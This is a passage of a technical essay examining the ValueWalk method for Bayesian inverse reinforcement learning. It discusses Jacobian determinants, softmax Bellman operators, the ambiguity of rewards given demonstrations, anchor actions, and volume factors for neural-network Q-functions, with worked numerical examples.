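The user can correct the samples afterwards by weighting each draw by its determinant, which recovers the intended distribution. The sampler must store either the determinant for each draw or the greedy policy from which to calculate it. In the two-state world, the unequal weights reduce the effective size of a set of independent draws to about 75% of the number drawn. On a large board the determinants may differ by many orders of magnitude, and a few draws could then carry almost all the weight. Reweighting needs the determinant only once per stored sample, whereas including it in the density would mean computing it many times for each HMC proposal, so reweighting could be a reasonable compromise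 when the weights are fairly even.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

The distortion disappears in the same world if the reward depends only on the state. Both actions in a state then earn the same immediate reward, so the agent goes to whichever state has the higher value and stays there, which gives a determinant of 0.1. Moving back and forth, or staying in whichever state it starts in, is optimal only when the two values are exactly equal. Since the determinant is constant apart from these ties, leaving it out has no effect.

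This might partly explain Bajgar and colleagues' remark, because their gridworld experiments used state-only rewards and sampled state values. This is a conjecture, since they don't name the environments in which they compared the samples.

State-only rewards don't always make the determinant constant, however. If the agent can stay in any square, state-only rewards rule out longer loops, because the agent would do better to stay in the loop's most valuable square. The determinant is therefore (1 − γ)^k, where k is the number of squares in which the agent would settle, which can vary with the rewards. Take a corridor of three squares in which the agent can stay or step to a neighbouring square, with an independent standard normal reward for each square. The agent would settle at either end if the middle reward is low enough to deter it from crossing, which means below ten times the lower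 end reward minus nine times the higher one. This has probability 2.9% under the prior but 23% if the determinant is left out, so the sampler would produce rewards with two places to settle about eight times as often as it should.

On Bajgar and colleagues' 3×3 board, the goal square ends the episode. If their sampler gives that square no future value, the determinant is 1 for any reward that makes the agent head for the goal from every square. The demonstrations show an expert doing this, so perhaps nearly all the samples had the same determinant. This argument would not apply to an environment with a separate reward for each action and no terminal state.

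A later experiment gives some indirect evidence about boards of this type. In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues used ValueWalk as a reference on 100 random 8×8 gridworlds, which also had one reward per state and randomly placed terminal states. If the sampler's prior matches the distribution that generated the rewards, 90% intervals from exact posterior samples should contain the true reward 90% of the time on average. ValueWalk's intervals contained it 88.8% of the time, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. The shortfall is small but probably real, since it is three standard errors. A slightly distorted prior or imperfect convergence of the chains could have caused it, but there is no sign of a large distortion in these environments.

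A more direct test would be to run the sampler without demonstrations, once with the determinant and once without, and compare both sets of samples with rewards drawn straight from the prior. These draws require no MCMC, so the correct distribution is easy to obtain. The user could solve the planning problem for a few thousand of them and count how often each policy, or each number of loops, occurs.

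### How the smooth maximum changes the determinant

Everything so far uses the hard maximum, as Algorithm 1 does in print. In practice, Bajgar and colleagues used softmax probabilities, which appear in Algorithm 3, the version for unknown transition probabilities. Implementing Algorithm 1 literally will therefore give a slightly different sampler from the one used in their experiments.

As the previous section showed, I − γP̄ is the exact Jacobian for the log-sum-exp but not for the softmax-weighted average of the Q-values. The difference comes from an entropy term. Garg and colleagues write the soft value of a policy as the expected Q-value plus an entropy term, E[Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)], which the Boltzmann policy maximises. At the maximum, a tiny change in the policy has no first-order effect on the value, so the derivative with respect to Q(s′,b) is just the direct effect of Q, π(b|s′).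 The softmax-weighted average uses the same probabilities but omits the entropy term, so the Boltzmann policy does not maximise it, and changes in the policy also affect the derivative.

Switching to the log-sum-exp doesn't make the determinant dispensable. In the two-state world with reliable moves, let p be the probability of staying in A and q the probability of staying in B. The determinant is then

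0.1 × (1 − 0.9(p + q − 1))

which runs smoothly from 0.01, when the agent always stays, to 0.19, when it always moves. The sharper the demonstrator's preferences, the closer p and q are to 0 or 1 and the more the determinant varies. For a demonstrator who is almost indifferent between actions, p and q are both near one half and the determinant stays close to 0.1.

### When two Q-functions give the same reward

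A more basic problem with the softmax-weighted average is that two different Q-functions can imply the same reward. Littman's 1996 doctoral thesis showed that this average can increase the distance between two sets of Q-values, which breaks the usual proof that there is only one solution. Asadi and Littman knew of no published MDP with two distinct solutions until they constructed one in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

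Their MDP has two states, one of them terminal, two actions and γ = 0.98. They solved it with value iteration, the repeated update described earlier, but replaced the maximum with a softmax-weighted average. For a range of softmax sharpness values, the updates have two fixed points. Both are Q-functions that satisfy the smoothed Bellman equation for the same reward, so the inverse operator maps both to that reward. The learning algorithm SARSA, which updates its Q-values from the actions it takes, moved back and forth between the two fixed points without converging when its sharpness parameter was 16.55.

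They also generated 200 random MDPs to see how common the problem is. With the softmax-weighted average, three MDPs had more than one fixed point, and value iteration had not finished after 1,000 iterations on eight MDPs. With mellowmax, their proposed replacement, value iteration finished on every MDP, and each had a single fixed point. Mellowmax is the scaled log-sum-exp with an average inside the logarithm instead of a sum.

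A smaller example makes the arithmetic visible. An agent can wait, which keeps it in the same state, or leave, which ends the episode with a reward of 0. Let γ = 0.95 and the softmax sharpness ᾱ be 1, and write x for the Q-value of waiting. The softmax-weighted average of the two Q-values is x multiplied by the probability of waiting, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so the implied reward for waiting is

R = x × (1 − 0.95 / (1 + e^(−x)))

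As x grows from zero, R rises to 0.335, falls to 0.268, and then rises again. Three Q-values, 0.96, 2.62 and 5.61, therefore give a reward of 0.30. With the hard maximum, only a Q-value of 0.30/0.05 = 6 gives this reward. With the log-sum-exp, R always increases with x, so again only one Q-value does.

A reward with three Q-functions gets counted three times, even if the sampler uses the exact Jacobian. With the determinant that ValueWalk uses, the distortion is larger at a reward of 0.30. The formula multiplies the density by 0.314, 0.115 and 0.053 at the three Q-values, whereas the true rates of change there are 0.132, 0.043 and 0.034 in magnitude. Summing the three ratios shows that this reward gets about 6.6 times the density the user specified, before normalisation.

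Only a narrow range of rewards is affected, though. If the reward for waiting has a standard normal prior, about 2.6% of the prior probability falls between 0.268 and 0.335. The width of this range is inversely proportional to ᾱ, so at ᾱ = 10 the share is roughly 0.3%. For a sharp softmax, this distortion is therefore probably much smaller than the one caused by leaving out the determinant, which shifted a fifth of the prior probability to a different policy in the two-state world. With two actions, as in this example, the problem appears only when γ exceeds about 0.91, but with three ways to leave instead of one, 0.83 would be enough.

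Theorem 1 in the ValueWalk paper relies on the ordinary change-of-variables formula, so it does not cover maps of this kind. The coarea formula is more general. It collects the probability from every point that maps to the same output and divides each contribution by the local stretching factor. *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a different problem, in which an agent is uncertain about its environment and learns from estimates that combine the reward it has just received with the value of the next state. Many combinations of reward and next state produce the same estimate. A sampler over rewards would have to collect probability in a similar way, which means finding all the Q-functions that fit each reward. That would be harder than the planning problem ValueWalk was designed to avoid, because an ordinary planner looks for only one solution.

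The softmax-weighted average can still be useful elsewhere. In *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018), deep Q-networks achieved higher test scores when this average replaced the maximum in computing their training targets, even though the resulting operator can have several fixed points. A game-playing agent only needs good actions, so it can tolerate several consistent sets of values. Here, each reward must have exactly one Q-function because the method uses the operator in reverse to convert between probability densities.

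Asadi and Littman listed Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning among the methods that use a Boltzmann operator, and suggested mellowmax as a possibly more stable replacement for this softmax-weighted average. Mellowmax and the log-sum-exp have the same derivatives, the Boltzmann probabilities, so I − γP̄ is exact for both. But with n actions and sharpness ω, mellowmax is lower than the scaled log-sum-exp by log(n)/ω, so the reward it implies for the same Q-function is higher by γ log(n)/ω. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and ω = 1, the difference is 0.62 for every transition that doesn't end the episode. A prior centred on zero therefore represents different beliefs under the two operators, and the user has to choose an operator before deciding what a typical reward is.

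## Which parts of a Q-function demonstrations determine

A prior centred on zero matters because, however many demonstrations there are, they leave one number per state for the prior to supply.

### Adding a constant to a state's Q-values

Adding a number c(s) to every Q-value in a state s multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the Boltzmann likelihood by exp(αc(s)), which cancels. The number can differ between states, so the likelihood depends only on the gaps between Q-values within each state.

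Take a state with two actions, "stay" and "move", with Q-values 9 and 10 and α = 1. The demonstrator moves 73.1% of the time. It would do the same with Q-values of −1 and 0, or 1,009 and 1,010. If the record contains 1,000 visits to this state and 731 moves, the best estimate of the gap is log(731/269) = 1.00, with a standard error of 0.07. With ten visits and seven moves, the estimate would be 0.85 and the standard error 0.69. More visits narrow the gap, but no number of them shows whether the Q-values are near 10 or near 1,000. (Strictly, the record determines α times the gap. A user who sets α to 2 would infer a gap of 0.5 from the same 731 moves.)

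### Advantages and state values

The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state, Adv(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). (Textbooks write A(s,a), but A is already a state in the running example.) If V is the scaled log-sum-exp, the Boltzmann probability of an action is exp(α Adv(s,a)), so the advantage is the log probability divided by α. If V is the hard maximum, the best action has an advantage of zero and the others have negative advantages. In both cases, adding c(s) to every Q-value at s also adds c(s) to V(s), so the advantages don't change.

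Substituting Q = Adv + V into the inverse Bellman operator gives

R = Adv + V − γPV

where (PV)(s,a) is the expected value of the next state. The demonstrations enter through Adv. V does not appear in the likelihood at all, so only the prior constrains it. With the log-sum-exp, this is the formula of Cao and colleagues from the first section, in which any choice of v gives a reward that explains the behaviour.

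In the two-state world with reliable moves and γ = 0.9, adding 5 to both Q-values in A raises the reward for staying in A by 0.5 and the reward for moving from A by 5, and lowers the reward for moving from B by 4.5. The lower reward for entering A exactly offsets the discounted increase in A's value, so the demonstrator in B behaves as before.

### How wide the reward posterior stays

Suppose every reward has an independent normal prior with mean zero and variance σ². With the advantages held fixed, the reward is a linear function of V. The determinant depends only on the policy, so it stays constant as V varies, as does the likelihood. The posterior density is therefore proportional to the exponential of a quadratic function of V, which makes V given the advantages exactly Gaussian. Its covariance is σ²(MᵀM)⁻¹, where M is the matrix that turns V into V − γPV, and only its mean depends on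 the advantages.

With σ = 1 in the two-state world, V has a standard deviation of 5.01 in each state, and the two values have a correlation of 0.989. Raising both values by ten changes each reward by only one, so the prior barely constrains their overall level. The difference between the two values is much better constrained, with a standard deviation of 0.74.

It follows that even if an unlimited record fixed the advantages exactly, the rewards for staying would still have a standard deviation of 0.50 and the rewards for moving 0.87, compared with 1 under the prior. In general, with n states and k actions, the prior variances add up to nkσ². Once the advantages are known, the rewards can vary only in the n directions that V controls, with the full variance σ² in each, so their variances add up to nσ². Whatever the transition probabilities, an average of 1/k of the prior variance remains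 however many demonstrations there are. With four actions per state, a typical reward keeps half its prior standard deviation.

ValueWalk samples the advantages and the state values together, but with a Gaussian prior, a sampler could run MCMC on the advantages alone and draw V exactly for each one. The covariance is the same for every draw, so one matrix factorisation would be enough for the whole run. With 144 states and four actions, MCMC would have 432 dimensions to explore instead of 576. It would also avoid a long, narrow region, which HMC explores slowly. In the two-state world at γ = 0.99, the average of the two state values has a standard deviation of 50, while their difference has one of 0.71.

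### When the determinant can be left out

As the previous section showed, leaving out the determinant changes only the probabilities of whole policies, so it cannot distort the distribution of V given the advantages. Once the demonstrations determine the policy in every state, all samples have the same determinant, so it cancels.

Omitting the determinant causes errors in states the demonstrator rarely or never visited. Suppose a long record shows that moving from A is better than staying by exactly 1, but the record contains no visits to B. With standard normal priors and the hard maximum, the probability that staying is optimal in B should be 51%. Without the determinant it is 67%, and further visits to A would not bring it closer to 51%. In rarely visited states, users most need the prior to be the one they specified.

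States with many recorded actions can cause the same problem if the demonstrator is nearly indifferent. If it moves 505 times out of 1,000, the estimated gap is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.06, so the greedy action remains uncertain. The log-sum-exp is less sensitive to this because the determinant is almost the same on either side of the tie.

### Anchor actions

Economists have worked with the same model since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. In place of an entropy bonus, their model adds a random shock to the reward of each action, which the agent can see and the researcher cannot. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale, the agent has the same Q-function and choice probabilities as one with an entropy bonus of weight 1. Records of states and actions therefore cannot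 distinguish the two agents.

The economists therefore faced the same ambiguity, which Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002. The usual remedy is to choose an anchor action in each state and assume its reward is known, typically zero. In John Rust's 1987 study of when a bus company replaces its engines, the anchor action is replacement. With α = 1, the rewards can then be computed in three steps.

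1. The logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities gives the gap between their Q-values. This supplies the Q-value of every action relative to the anchor.
2. The anchor's reward is zero, so V(s) = −log π(anchor|s) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,anchor) V(s′). This equation is linear, with no maximum in it, and has one solution when γ is below 1.
3. R = Adv + V − γPV gives the remaining rewards.

The first step comes from Hotz and Miller in 1993. Rust's method solved the agent's planning problem for every candidate reward, as PolicyWalk does, and Hotz and Miller used the log ratios to avoid solving it repeatedly. Value-space sampling avoids this in a similar way, but it keeps a distribution over V, whereas the economists fix V by assumption.

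The two-state world shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose the demonstrator moves from A 73.1% of the time and stays in B 98.2% of the time. These are the Boltzmann probabilities when the Q-values for staying and moving are 9 and 10 in A, and 12 and 8 in B. With reliable moves, γ = 0.9 and the log-sum-exp, all five rows below reproduce this behaviour exactly.

| How V is chosen | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move | V(A) | V(B) |
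|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = 0 everywhere | −1.31 | −0.31 | −0.02 | −4.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Staying earns 0 | 0 | 12.66 | 0 | −15.66 | 13.13 | 0.18 |
| Moving earns 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 2.25 | 0 | 20.68 | 22.63 |
| Rewards in each state sum to 0 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 1.46 | −1.46 | 13.55 | 14.76 |
| Posterior mean, standard normal prior | 0.01 | −0.71 | 1.49 | −0.79 | 13.20 | 15.11 |

In the first row, the reward is the logarithm of the choice probability. Cao and colleagues argue that many maximum-entropy IRL methods tacitly use this reward, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator doesn't look ahead. The second row uses a poorly chosen anchor. Its rewards fit the behaviour as well as any others, but their density under the standard normal prior is 87 orders of magnitude lower than that of the rewards in the last row.

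Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, because any pattern of choices can be explained by some reward with a zero anchor. That is true as long as the environment stays the same. Cao and colleagues want the actual reward so that they can predict behaviour when the environment changes, and those predictions depend on the anchor. Suppose the same demonstrator stopped caring about the future (γ = 0). It would move from A 32% of the time if moving earns 0, but almost always if staying earns 0.

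A Bayesian user can express an anchor in the prior by giving one action's reward a very small variance, and ValueWalk can use that prior unchanged. Fixing the reward at exactly zero is harder because, as with state-only rewards, almost every Q-table would then imply a reward outside the allowed set. The sampler would have to propose advantages and solve the linear equation in step 2 for V.

### Restricting the reward

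Assuming that rewards depend only on the state can also remove the ambiguity. According to Kang, the reward is determined up to a constant if adding a constant is the only change to V that, within each state, alters every action's reward by the same amount. The two-state world meets this condition. Staying and moving lead to different states, so the gap between their Q-values determines the difference between V(A) and V(B), leaving only the overall level free. The likelihood now depends on V, and the rule that one kth of the variance remains no longer applies.

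The condition fails on a chessboard where the agent must step to a neighbouring square every turn. Every action leads from a black square to a white one or from a white square to a black one. Adding x to the value of every black square therefore never changes a choice, but it raises the rewards of black squares by x and lowers those of white squares by γx. If the agent could also stay put, only the ambiguity about the constant would remain.

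Adversarial IRL, a popular alternative to Bayesian methods, has the same limits. It trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's transitions from an imitator's, and trains the imitator to fool the classifier. Kang shows that under deterministic transitions, even perfect training recovers only the advantages. Recovering the reward from the advantages requires a state-only reward, deterministic transitions, a sufficiently connected and well-covered environment, and training that reaches the optimum.

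Cao and colleagues warn that their remedy, a second environment or discount factor, may lead to badly conditioned equations, which would turn small errors in the estimated choice probabilities into large errors in the reward. Demonstrations from a second environment would do the most to narrow the posterior, but they also bring the planning loop back into value-space samplers, because their likelihood depends on the optimal Q-function of the proposed reward in that environment.

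### Error bars without a prior

Some quantities don't depend on V. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that the difference in value between two policies is the same for every reward that explains the behaviour, provided the discount factor and transition probabilities stay the same. The log choice probabilities can therefore be used in place of the unknown reward. In all five rows of the table above, an agent that starts in A and always stays collects 7.55 more discounted reward than one that always moves. As demonstrations accumulate, the posterior over this difference would narrow around 7.55, even though the individual rewards stay uncertain. Much of the uncertainty in the reward posterior therefore doesn't matter for comparing policies in the demonstrator's own environment.

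When they do need the reward itself, van der Laan and colleagues fix its average in each state under a reference policy. Putting all the weight on one action gives an anchor, and equal weights with an average of zero give the case in the fourth row of the table. They can use any machine-learning method to estimate the choice and transition probabilities. They then calculate the quantity of interest and add a correction that removes the leading error caused by estimating those probabilities. This gives confidence intervals that shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trajectories.

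These intervals can shrink to zero width because the normalisation has already fixed V, while the Bayesian posterior stays wide because V is still uncertain. The estimator also assumes that every state and action has a probability bounded away from zero, so it doesn't cover a state like the unvisited B above, where a Bayesian method would fall back on the prior. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is another attempt to make the target explicit. It picks one reward from the compatible set by least squares and proves finite-sample error bounds. The posterior mean in the last row of the table is also a least-squares choice, since under that prior it is the compatible reward with the smallest sum of squares.

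### The claim that Q-based likelihoods are irrational

Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that Q-values should not be used in the likelihood because the resulting posterior updates can be irrational. Their standard of rationality comes from Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, who update beliefs with a loss function instead of a likelihood. One of its conditions is that if one observation fits a set of parameter values worse than another observation does, and both fit the remaining values equally well, then the set should have lower posterior probability after the first observation than after the second.

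Mandyam and colleagues give a counterexample with one parameter θ, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The loss, which is the negative of the Q-value, is zero when θ is negative and equal to the observed number otherwise. Non-negative values of θ fit an observation of 1 worse than an observation of 0.5, so they should have less probability after an observation of 1. But Mandyam and colleagues calculate a probability of 0.387 after observing 1 and 0.378 after observing 0.5.

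But the first number is miscalculated. Their formula for it, e⁻¹/(1 + e⁻¹), equals 0.269, not 0.387, and with the correct value the example satisfies the condition. A different Q-function would not fix the argument either. If a set of parameter values has weight m after the update and the rest have weight r, the set's posterior probability is m/(m + r). A worse fit on the set lowers m and leaves r unchanged, so the probability must fall.

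The Boltzmann likelihood, with its denominator, is a proper probability distribution over actions for every reward, so multiplying it by a prior is Bayes' rule. Bissiri and colleagues point out that their procedure coincides with Bayesian updating when the likelihood is known. The update is Bayesian even if the likelihood is a bad model of how people or animals choose.

The missing denominator in Ramachandran and Amir's original formula is a problem. Adding 1 to every reward leaves the behaviour unchanged, but at γ = 0.9 and α = 1 it multiplies the unnormalized weight of each recorded action by e¹⁰, about 22,000.

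If the objection were right, it would apply equally to PolicyWalk, AVRIL and ValueWalk, because all three use the Boltzmann likelihood. For a given reward, ValueWalk evaluates that likelihood at the same Q-values as PolicyWalk would.

The peer-reviewed version, *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023), gives two more ordinary reasons for the method. The optimal Q-function is hard to learn from a few demonstrations, and if the user chooses the wrong family of functions to represent it, the likelihood may never converge to the right one. The first concern applies when a method fits Q to the data, as AVRIL does, and much less when the transition probabilities are known and a planner can calculate Q from each candidate reward. The second is a fair concern about neural networks, and it applies to samplers in both reward space and value space once the environment is too large for a table.

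Mandyam and colleagues instead estimate the likelihood from a library of demonstrations by other agents whose rewards are known. A candidate reward scores well if agents with similar rewards took similar actions in similar states. This removes planning from the sampling loop but requires the library, and the ambiguity remains. They prove that their posterior concentrates on the set of rewards under which the observations are equally likely, and within that set it still depends on the prior. On a 5×5 gridworld, their average reward belonged to the right set but was clearly wrong in some squares. They attribute this to the difficulty of estimating 25 separate rewards, though rewards that no demonstration can tell apart might produce the same errors.

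## ValueWalk with neural-network Q-functions

A table of Q-values cannot cover an environment with infinitely many states, such as one whose state is the angle and speed of a swinging pole. Bajgar and colleagues therefore replace the table with a small neural network that gives a Q-value for any state and action, and they run MCMC over the network's weights. Sampling still requires no planning, and they describe this as the first MCMC method for Bayesian IRL in continuous state spaces. But Theorem 1 does not apply here, because the weights and rewards no longer correspond one to one.

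### Algorithm 2

A network implies a reward for each of infinitely many state-action pairs, so the user has to pick a finite list of pairs, called the evaluation points, at which to calculate rewards. For each candidate set of weights θ, Algorithm 2 does the following.

1. For every evaluation point (s,a), collect one or more possible next states s′.
2. Compute R(s,a) = Q_θ(s,a) − γ × the average of max_b Q_θ(s′,b) over those next states.
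3. Calculate the density of the resulting list of rewards under a Gaussian-process prior.
4. Calculate the Boltzmann likelihood of the demonstrations from the network's Q-values.
5. Multiply the two numbers and return the product.

HMC accepts or rejects the weights and the rewards together, as in the finite version.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a multivariate normal distribution. Here the correlation between the rewards at two points is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the points and ℓ is a constant called the lengthscale, so closer points have more strongly correlated rewards. Bajgar and colleagues set ℓ by hand to roughly the standard deviation of a feature's change in one time step, which gave 0.2 for two of their three test environments and 0.03 for the third, Lunar Lander. The Lunar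 Lander lengthscale is so short that if two consecutive states differ by one lengthscale in each of the eight features, their rewards have a correlation of only e⁻⁴, or about 0.02. Under this prior, the rewards of successive steps are therefore almost independent, and inferring the reward at one point gives little information about the reward a few steps later.

The printed algorithm omits γ from step 2, although the equation in the text includes it. This is almost certainly a misprint, but code that copied it would sample as if γ were 1, which leaves the overall level of the Q-values almost unconstrained.

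Bajgar and colleagues suggest extending the sampled rewards to the rest of the state space by fitting a warped Gaussian process, which can represent skewed distributions, and then training an apprentice on the result with ordinary reinforcement learning. In their experiments, they skipped these steps and chose actions directly from the sampled Q-functions. For continuous actions, they replace the sum in the Boltzmann likelihood with an integral and approximate it with sampled actions, which becomes impractical when actions have many dimensions. They mention a safe-navigation experiment with continuous actions but report results only for gridworlds and three tasks with a few discrete actions.

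### Estimating the value of the next state

In a continuous environment, the expected value of the next state is an integral that the sampler has to approximate. The approximation method depends on what the user knows.

- With a simulator or a learned model that can produce next states, the sampler draws several and averages their values.
- With a formula for the density p(s′|s,a), the sampler can draw next states from some other distribution q and weight each value by p/q. This works well only if q resembles p.
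- With nothing but recorded trajectories, the sampler uses the single next state that actually followed. The evaluation points must then be recorded steps.

AVRIL relies on recorded next states, and Bajgar and colleagues also used them in their control experiments to keep the comparison fair. This is exact in a deterministic environment, because the recorded next state is the only possible one. CartPole and Acrobot follow deterministic equations of motion and Lunar Lander adds only a little randomness to the engines, so the approximation probably did little harm in these tests.

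Estimating the reward from a single recorded step does more harm when transitions are random. In the two-state world, suppose moving from A reaches B 80% of the time, with V(A) = 10, V(B) = 12 and a Q-value of 10 for moving. The true reward is −0.44. A single step gives an estimate of −0.8 if the move succeeded and 1 if it failed. These average to −0.44, so the estimate is unbiased. But a normal prior depends on the square of the reward, and the average square is 0.71 instead of 0.19. The 0.52 difference is γ² times the variance of the next state's value. The more the next state's value varies, the lower the prior density, so the sampler favours Q-functions that are too flat.

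A smooth prior makes this worse. If the data contain a successful and a failed attempt at the same move from A, the method assigns two different rewards to one state-action pair, which is impossible under a Gaussian process without a noise term. In 2026 Bajgar and colleagues called the single-successor estimate crude, but argued that it improves when the data contain many transitions from the same or nearby states. That is true if the estimates are averaged, but Algorithm 2 doesn't average them. Adding a noise term to the Gaussian process would have roughly that effect.

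Drawing m next states from a simulator reduces the excess from 0.52 to 0.52/m. But the printed algorithm draws new next states every time it evaluates the density, so the density changes slightly between evaluations. HMC's acceptance test is exact only if the density stays fixed along the path. Drawing the next states once and reusing them for the whole run would avoid this problem.

### The missing volume factor

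Algorithm 2 has no counterpart to the determinant in the finite version. It couldn't use an ordinary determinant, which exists only for square matrices, because the matrix J of derivatives of the rewards with respect to the network's weights has m rows, one per evaluation point, and n columns, one per weight.

The paper gives neither n nor m, but both can be estimated. The table assumes that the networks have bias terms and one output per action, and that the evaluation points are the recorded steps. Bajgar and colleagues reused the demonstrations of Chan and van der Schaar, who kept every 20th step in CartPole and Acrobot and every 5th step in Lunar Lander. The episode lengths are rough values for trained agents: 500 steps in CartPole, 80 in Acrobot and 250 in Lunar Lander.

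| Task | Hidden layers | Weights | Points, 1 trajectory | Points, 15 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | one of 8 units | 58 | 25 | 375 |
| Acrobot | one of 16 units | 163 | 4 | 60 |
| Lunar Lander | two of 24 units | 916 | 50 | 750 |

On these assumptions, there were more weights than points in every test except CartPole with three or more trajectories. If the sampler used every step of each episode instead, there would usually be more points than weights, so both cases matter.

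When a network has fewer weights (n) than there are evaluation points (m), varying the weights can reach only an n-dimensional surface inside the m-dimensional space of possible reward lists. The volume factor is then √det(JᵀJ), which measures how much area on the surface a small box of weights covers. Suppose a network has a single weight w and gives rewards of w and w² at two evaluation points. The possible rewards form a parabola, and JᵀJ = 1 + 4w², so a small change in w moves the rewards √17 ≈ 4.1 times as far at w = 2 as at w = 0. Algorithm 2 omits this factor, so it gives a stretch of the parabola near w = 2 only about a quarter of the probability it should have relative to an equally long stretch near w = 0.

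The factor would not solve every problem. If the rewards depended linearly on the weights, it would be constant, and the sampler could leave it out. Even then, with independent standard normal priors at the m points, the average variance of the rewards on the surface would be n/m instead of 1. For CartPole, with n = 58 weights and m = 375 points, the standard deviation would be 0.39. Evaluating the user's prior at more points would tighten it further.

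When the network has more weights than there are points at which rewards are evaluated, the weights can always change in some directions without affecting any of those rewards. The likelihood constrains some of these directions, but not enough when data are scarce. With one Acrobot trajectory, the 163 weights would be constrained by only four rewards and eight gaps between Q-values.

JᵀJ is now singular, so its determinant is zero. A factor of √det(JJᵀ) would handle the directions in weight space that affect the rewards, but the user would also have to specify a distribution over the directions that don't. Suppose a reward is the product of two weights, w₁w₂, and has a standard normal prior. The prior doesn't determine how to split a reward of 1 between the two weights, and the density that Algorithm 2 assigns to the weights integrates to infinity. Limiting both weights to between −10 and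 10 makes the integral finite but changes the reward prior. The amount of weight space that produces a reward near r is proportional to log(100/|r|), so the probability of a reward near 0.01, relative to one near 1, becomes twice what the user specified.

### Is there a prior over the weights?

Without a prior over the weights, the product that Algorithm 2 returns has an infinite integral for almost any network. Suppose the network uses ELU, ReLU or tanh activations, and the bias of one hidden unit in the first layer keeps decreasing. Eventually the unit's output is practically the same in every recorded state, and lowering the bias further changes nothing. The product then stays near a positive constant however low the bias goes, so its integral over the weights is infinite and it can't be normalized into a probability distribution. A proper prior over the weights would prevent this. With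 at least as many points as weights, the volume factor would also keep the bias from drifting, because it falls to zero when a weight no longer affects the rewards.

The only prior that Algorithm 2 takes as input is the reward prior, and Bajgar and colleagues mention no prior over the weights in the main text or the appendix. The paper links to no code that would show whether they used one. They may well have, because they ran HMC in Pyro, a software library in which users normally declare a distribution for each variable they sample. If so, the distribution they sampled from includes both priors multiplied together, and even without any demonstrations the rewards would not follow the Gaussian process alone.

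If there was no prior over the weights, the chain could drift indefinitely without any obvious sign, since a finite run always produces a finite set of samples. The R̂ statistic might reveal a drift, but the paper reports it only for the gridworld. A convergence check would also be useful because Bajgar and colleagues let the software tune HMC's step size but not its mass matrix, which rescales directions of different widths. With a single step size for all the weights, the narrowest direction limits how far the sampler can move in the widest.

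### Most likely functions and most likely weights

The same volume factor appears in a debate about training neural networks. Ordinary training with weight decay finds the most probable weights under a normal prior over weights. In *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023) point out that the network with these weights usually isn't the most probable function. They start from a density p(θ) over the weights, which gives the function's values at the evaluation points a density of p(θ)/√det(JᵀJ). This formula, which they credit to Wolpert, requires at least as many function values as weights. ValueWalk converts a density over rewards into a density over weights, so it would multiply by the square root instead of dividing by it.

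Leaving out the factor also has different consequences in the two settings. Posterior averages are the same whether calculated over weights or functions, so sampling from the posterior under a prior over weights never requires the factor. It matters to Qiu and colleagues only because they look for the peak of a density, and the peak moves when the variables change. Algorithm 2, however, uses a density over rewards as if it were a density over weights, which changes the distribution itself and makes averages wrong too.

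Three of their findings would apply to anyone who added the factor to ValueWalk. First, the correct volume factor for a network depends on the choice of evaluation points, because they determine how much each input counts in the distance between two functions. Second, in a regression test with 400 training examples, the error of the most probable function fell as evaluation points were added, up to about 200. Third, confining the points to a tenth of the input range made the results worse.

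Symmetry is also a problem. Swapping two hidden units leaves the function unchanged, and Qiu and colleagues prove that JᵀJ is singular wherever the swap also leaves the weights unchanged, which happens when the two units are identical. At these points, the density is infinite in their method, whatever the data, but would be zero in ValueWalk, so HMC would avoid them. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of JᵀJ removes the singularity in both cases.

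The determinant also takes a lot of computation, which grows with the number of function values times the square of the number of weights. For 916 weights and 1,000 points, that is about 800 million multiplications per evaluation. A GPU can handle this, but the No-U-Turn Sampler may need hundreds of evaluations for each sample. For large networks, Qiu and colleagues instead penalise how much the network's outputs change when its weights change by a small random amount. This approximation gave about the same accuracy as ordinary training on image classification, and they conclude that the factor is most useful when the prior is well justified. That condition matters in Bayesian IRL because the results depend heavily on the prior.

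### The control tasks

Bajgar and colleagues presented their results in July 2024 at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. They used the same three simulated tasks as Chan and van der Schaar's tests of AVRIL. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced. In Acrobot, it swings up a double pendulum by driving one joint. In Lunar Lander, it lands a spacecraft. The demonstrators were reinforcement-learning agents already trained on the tasks.

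Each task had 1,000 demonstration trajectories. Bajgar and colleagues set aside 100 for testing and divided the rest into five splits. They trained on the first 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 trajectories of each split, with α = 3. Each apprentice played 300 test episodes, always choosing the action whose sampled Q-values had the highest median.

The baselines were AVRIL; behavioural cloning, which learns to predict the demonstrator's actions; and energy-based distribution matching (EDM), an imitation method that also models which states the demonstrator visits. Bajgar and colleagues took the baseline scores from Chan and van der Schaar, who had averaged ten runs with their own random choices of trajectories. ValueWalk and the baselines therefore did not learn from the same demonstrations, and ValueWalk had only five runs, so small differences in score mean little.

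With 15 trajectories, both ValueWalk and AVRIL performed close to the level of the demonstrators, but ValueWalk reached that level with fewer. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that this is because ValueWalk keeps a distribution over Q-functions, whereas AVRIL uses a single one, which is risky when data are scarce.

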